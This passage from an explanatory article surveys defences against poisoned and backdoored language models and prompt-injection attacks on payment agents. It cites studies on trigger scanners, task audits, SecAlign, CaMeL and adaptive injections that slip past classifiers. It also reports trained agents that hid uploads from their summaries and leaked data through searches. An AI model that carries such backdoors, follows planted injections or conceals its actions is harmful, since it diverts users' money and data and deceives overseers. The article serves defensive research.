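A company that adapts a model for its own use has fewer people to check the training data. If it downloads a public dataset, it relies on whoever compiled it. The developer of the original model may not catch the problem either. Researchers have fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on poisoned examples, and since those models' weights are not public, the data must have passed through a commercial fine-tuning service. Those experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and services may now screen uploads more strictly. The poison affects only the company's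 own copy of the model.

A downloaded model may already contain a backdoor that survives the company's own fine-tuning. But for most attackers, poisoning an open-weight model may not be worth the effort. The swarm beat Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 99% of scenarios without poisoning. By the formula q · (s′ − s), a 10% chance of planting a perfect backdoor would therefore add at most 0.1 percentage points to the attacker's success rate. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the same chance could add up to 6.6 points. A backdoor would still appeal to an attacker who wanted to avoid visible instructions on the invoice.

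The vulnerability of open-weight models to prompt injection also makes it easier to poison the records that a teacher model collects from the web. If a developer uses an open-weight model as the teacher, an attacker can download the same model and test injections on it privately as often as they like. The attacker would still have to guess which pages the teacher will visit and get the resulting records past the developer's filters. Making the teacher more resistant to prompt injection would make this attack harder, which would help protect the next model's training data as well as the current user.

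## Which defences work against which attack?

No published defence stops both attacks on its own. Screening and scanning can expose poisoned training, but only for some kinds of trigger. Filters and special training reduce the effect of adversarial suffixes, but attackers who adapt get past many of these defences. Limits on the agent's actions apply to both attacks, but they fail when the harmful action looks like one the agent is supposed to take.

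### Controlling the training data

A developer can record where each training example came from and accept only trusted sources. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends securing the whole build pipeline as one of several layers of defence. Accepting only trusted sources would exclude a stranger's dataset but would not stop environment poisoning, where the developer's own teacher model writes the bad example. The developer would also have to log every page the teacher visited to trace such an example to its origin.

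Screening the content of training examples has worked poorly. The guard models that Boisvert and colleagues tested caught at most 7.8% of directly poisoned records. Neither measure affects adversarial suffixes, which an attacker computes after training.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can examine the weights. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for this purpose at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and has four steps:

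1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings, and the outputs often contain poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. Find strings that recur across these outputs.
3. Cut the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and score each one.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

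The score in step 3 is an average over several prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate, L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. All three should be low for a real trigger.

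The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because fragments of it often set off the backdoor too. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore these fragments.

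These rates apply to triggers that are fixed pieces of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond instead to small strings spread over a conversation, or to the model being fine-tuned. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft Research, exploits the way a model encodes the position of each token, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input text.

Triggers based on meaning are also hard to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise. Of 512 outputs sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the idea behind step 1, not the whole scanner. The research post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes tools that reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity. The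 tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A fixed phrase in an invoice footer fits the scanner's assumptions better. However, step 4 requires a measure of harm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used separate measures for repeated sentences and insecure code. Someone scanning a banking agent would have to write a third measure for payments. The scanner also requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't run it.

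### Auditing a model that has no trigger phrase

If a kind of task triggers the poisoned behaviour, there is no trigger phrase to reconstruct. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) instead compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. The method needs only queries to both models and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position.

It first gives both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and measures how far their next-token predictions differ:

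D = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½ · (p + q)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. D is zero when the models agree. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes predictions, so the three tasks with the largest average D go through a second stage, which samples 90 responses per task from each model. The test reports poisoning if some string appears in at least 60% (54) of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

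The team poisoned 108 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the *PoisonForge* method. The audit named the right task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. It also named the right task for 61 of 108 Qwen models. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

Even that false-positive rate matters if poisoning is rare. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 models carried a successful attack, the audit would flag about 8 of them along with 33 clean models, so only about one flagged model in five would be poisoned.

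When Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 of these poisoned models, it flagged none. It also flagged only two of four models that did have a trigger phrase, a weaker result than in its original tests. Conversely, the task audit would probably miss a footer phrase unless its test prompts happened to contain it.

The audit has other limits:

- **The list of tasks.** With the poisoned task missing from the list, the audit declared 100 of the 108 models clean.
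- **Varied training data.** When the clean data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the audit named the right task for at most two of 12 models. Passing ten tasks to the second stage raised this to eight, for about three times the computing cost.
- **Varied wording.** One attack rotated its planted content among five aliases. It still worked more than 60% of the time, but no single alias was common enough to be reported.
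- **A poisoned base model.** Poison from pretraining would be in both models, so comparing them might not reveal it.

The 60% threshold would also be too high for payments, where diverting one invoice in ten is already serious.

The experiments also help answer a question *PoisonForge* left open, whether full fine-tuning resists poison or the earlier runs used too low a learning rate. In one set of 72 fully fine-tuned models, 16 attacks succeeded, all at the higher of the learning rates tested. The audit identified the right task in 15 of those 16.

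After defenders find a backdoor, they still have to remove it. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues propose a removal method much like the one Huang and colleagues tested. They found that the planted backdoors cluster with the unknown ones in the model's internal representations.

### Filtering improbable text

An early idea for stopping optimised strings was to reject text with a high perplexity:

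perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

The GCG suffixes that Mu and colleagues computed typically score in the thousands, while AutoPoison's responses score about 5. These scores come from different models, but the gap is so large that almost any threshold would catch the suffixes and miss the poisoned responses.

Attackers have since adapted by penalising unnatural text in their searches, as in ToolHijacker and *SEAL*, or by having a language model write the injection, as in TAP. Real invoices also contain improbable text, such as account numbers and reference codes, so a strict filter would reject some of them.

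### Training models to separate instructions from data

StruQ and SecAlign change the model instead of filtering its input. StruQ reserves special tokens to mark where data begin and end, and software deletes these tokens from incoming text so that an attacker can't forge them. Training examples then train the model to follow legitimate instructions and ignore those inside the data (*May I have your Attention?*, 2025).

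*SecAlign* (2024) uses preference training. Each example x combines a user's instruction with data containing an injected one. The preferred answer y_w responds to the user, and the rejected answer y_l responds to the injection. Training minimises

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. It falls as the model shifts probability from the injected task's answer to the user's.

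Both methods stopped almost all handwritten injections in their original tests. They also seemed to stop GCG, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that this result came mainly from tests of one injected request, to print a fixed word. *May I have your Attention?* reports a success rate of about 60% for GCG against StruQ.

SecAlign is harder to beat. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) did so by attacking successive snapshots saved during the defensive training, starting each search with the suffix that had beaten the previous snapshot. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. In a test on 20 samples, it succeeded 80% of the time against one SecAlign model, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG given the same number of steps. These results show that working suffixes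 exist, but outside attackers would rarely have the snapshots, so they may not find such suffixes easily.

The training can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with every injection at the end of the data, as SecAlign does for its simulated attacks. The model's success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 59.8% to 15.5% because it had learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, which was often the user's request. Sometimes it returned nothing. Moving about half of the injections to the start raised task success to 84.5%. Task success stayed at 15.5% when the model was trained on an older model's answers instead of its own.

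The attack success rate was 14.7% for the original model, 1.9% for the repaired model and 0% for the damaged model, which was too damaged to be useful.

None of this training removes a backdoor. In the experiments with marked injections, a trigger could still make a model follow an injected instruction about 98% of the time after SecAlign.

### Injections that wait

An attacker can get backdoor-like behaviour without poisoning anything, by telling the agent to act only once a condition is met. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compared such delayed injections with immediate ones in 896 matched pairs. Across seven models, delayed injections led to the harmful tool call 16.5% of the time on average, and immediate ones 2.4%. Grok-4.20 never followed the immediate injections but followed the delayed ones 34.2% of the time. Delayed injections were most effective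 when the condition was a polite closing remark from the user.

Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model stopped every immediate injection in tests. Delayed injections succeeded 11.8% of the time, down from 27.3% without the defence, and only after the user sent the message that met the injection's condition. SecAlign's training examples contain only one exchange, which may be why the protection doesn't last into the next exchange.

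With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless documents, three released injection classifiers caught between 13.4% and 52.7% of documents with delayed injections. After training on examples of the attack, they caught 87.8% to 99.2%. In live tests, two of the retrained classifiers cut the attack's success rate from 34.3% to about 8%, but they let through more immediate injections than Meta-SecAlign did, so the two kinds of defence complement each other.

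Szczepaniak and colleagues also built a fast classifier, DeFuse, that scores overlapping 15-word windows and flags a document if any window scores too high. If each of N windows has an independent false-positive rate p, the rate for the document is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, a document with 402 windows (about 2,000 words) would be wrongly flagged 98% of the time, so the threshold has to depend on document length. With false positives limited to 5%, DeFuse reduced the attack's success rate to 3.0%. DeFuse has no added protection against an attacker who changes the wording to avoid detection.

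### When the attacker adapts

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such adaptation matters. In each of six rounds, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier injections with their success counts, guesses what kind of defence is in place and writes a new injection. It has no access to the defence or the agent's reasoning. The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

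| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text as data) | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (language model that removes injections) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
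| DRIFT (checks actions against a plan) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent (restricts tool calls) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE (checks where arguments came from) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL (separates planning from reading) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard appeared to stop the fixed attack completely, but more than a quarter of the adapted attacks got past it. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The adapted text contained no command and read like an ordinary change of payment details, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

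The adapted attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required every injection to be new. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure is the fairer estimate of the risk. The figures for ordinary tasks have a standard error of about six points because they come from only 57 tasks.

A defence prevents fewer attacks when the model already resists most of them. On Claude Haiku 4.5, adapted attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time without a defence and 0.5% of the time with CaMeL. However, CaMeL also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.2% to 40.4%.

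### Keeping untrusted text away from planning

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. A reading model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

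For the invoice, the program would have three steps:

1. Open the invoice.
2. Have the reading model extract the amount due.
3. Pay that amount to account B.

Tracking origins in this way is called information-flow control. A value computed from others inherits all of their sources:

sources(f(x, y)) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

If the program adds a fee from the user's settings to the invoice amount, the total still counts as coming partly from the invoice. The policy can allow that for the amount while requiring

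sources(recipient) ⊆ {user}

An injected string could still make the reading model output 9,000 instead of 900, so the amount needs its own limit. But the string can't put account C in the recipient field. In AutoDojo's banking tests, neither the fixed nor the adapted attack succeeded against CaMeL on any of the five models.

The drawback is that many real tasks depend on what the agent reads. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planning model can't write the program without knowing what is on the list. CaMeL also needs policies written for each kind of work. Ma and colleagues left it out of their tests on a second, more open-ended benchmark for that reason, and because earlier tests on that benchmark had found that it completed no tasks.

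ROPE applies only the check on origins, so it interferes less. On the second benchmark, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 43.3% of ordinary tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without it. Adapted attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% without a defence.

### Does the separation stop a backdoor?

None of these tests used a poisoned model, so we have to reason about backdoors from the design. Suppose the footer phrase is the trigger and both of CaMeL's models have the backdoor. The planning model never receives the invoice, so it writes the correct program. The reading model receives the phrase and may return account C, but the program calls it to extract an amount, not an account. Separating the two models therefore helps against a trigger in a document as well as an injected string.

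This defence doesn't help if the trigger is in the user's message. The planning model has to read that message, and a backdoored planner could write account C into the program. If the software treats everything in the program as coming from the user, the payment passes the check. The same applies to a backdoor that responds to a topic, a kind of task or the company name in a file path. A stricter check would require the account number to appear in the user's message. ROPE's rule that sensitive values must trace back to the user might do this, but nobody has tested it on a backdoored planner.

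### Limiting the action itself

A limit at the commitment point applies whatever caused the action. If the bank's software pays only accounts that the user has approved, it will reject a payment to account C whether the cause was a string, a footer phrase or the user's own wording. This applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises invoices doesn't need a payment tool.

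The rules that limit an agent's actions must come from outside the model. Progent uses a language model to derive its policy from the user's request, and DRIFT uses one to plan the permitted steps. If either model had the backdoor, it could write rules that allow the attack.

Sandboxing means running the agent where it can reach only certain files and network addresses. It helps against the command-line backdoor, which needs to download a script from the attacker's server. It also limits the damage from coding agents that delete their workspace, provided a copy exists elsewhere. It does little to protect payments, because the agent has to reach outside the sandbox to make them.

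Human confirmation can cover cases that fixed rules can't. The software should display the recipient and amount from the tool call itself. The agent's summary isn't reliable, since the models that Pallakonda and colleagues trained never mentioned their uploads. Requests also need to be rare enough that people read them. If an agent makes 2,000 payments a month and 40 go to new accounts, asking about those 40 is more likely to catch account C than asking about all 2,000.

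### When the harmful action looks normal

All of these limits work only if the attacker's action visibly differs from a legitimate one. A new supplier's account isn't on any approved list, so the user has to approve it, and might also approve an attacker posing as a supplier. If the user says "pay this bill" without naming a recipient, the software has nothing to compare with the invoice. In AutoDojo's tests on GPT-4o-mini without a defence, adapted attacks succeeded 32.3% of the time when the request specified everything and 60.5% when some detail had to come from outside content. The tasks also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that naming account B in the request gives some protection by itself.

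Other harmful actions use permissions the agent needs. The agents that Zhang and Pei trained leaked data through what looked like ordinary searches, so blocking the leak would have meant restricting search. A poisoned medical model does harm through its advice, and there may be no tool call to block. The remaining options are to check the content, as Alber and colleagues did using a medical database, or to find the poison before deployment.

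The table below summarises how well each defence works. M marks a measured result, and R marks a conclusion drawn from how the defence works, which none of these studies tested. Percentages in the rows for classifiers, SecAlign and CaMeL are attack success rates.

| Defence | Optimised string | Readable injection | Backdoor: fixed phrase in a document | Backdoor: user's topic or task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
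| Screening training data | No effect (R) | No effect (R) | Guard models caught at most 7.8% of directly poisoned records (M) | Probably weak, as the examples look ordinary (R) |
| Trigger reconstruction | No effect (R) | No effect (R) | Flagged 41 of 47 models with fixed triggers (M) | Flagged 0 of 18 task-poisoned models (M) |
| Localize-and-Detect | No effect (R) | No effect (R) | Misses it unless a test prompt contains the phrase (R) | Named the task for 45 of 53 successful attacks on Llama (M) |
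| Perplexity filter | Catches gibberish, misses natural text (R) | Misses it (R) | Misses a natural phrase (R) | No effect (R) |
| Injection classifier (PIGuard) | Uncertain (R) | 28.0% after adaptation (M) | Misses a phrase that isn't an instruction (R) | No effect (R) |
| SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign | Up to 96% with training snapshots (M) | 1.9% on AgentDojo, 11.8% if delayed (M) | About 98% for injections marked with a trigger (M) | No effect (R) |
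| CaMeL | Can't change the recipient (R) | 0.0% in banking (M) | Planner never sees the phrase (R) | Fails if the planner's own values count as the user's (R) |
| Approved recipients only | Blocks account C (R) | Blocks account C (R) | Blocks account C (R) | Blocks account C (R) |
| Human confirmation | Works if the person notices account C (R) | Same (R) | Same (R) | Same (R) |
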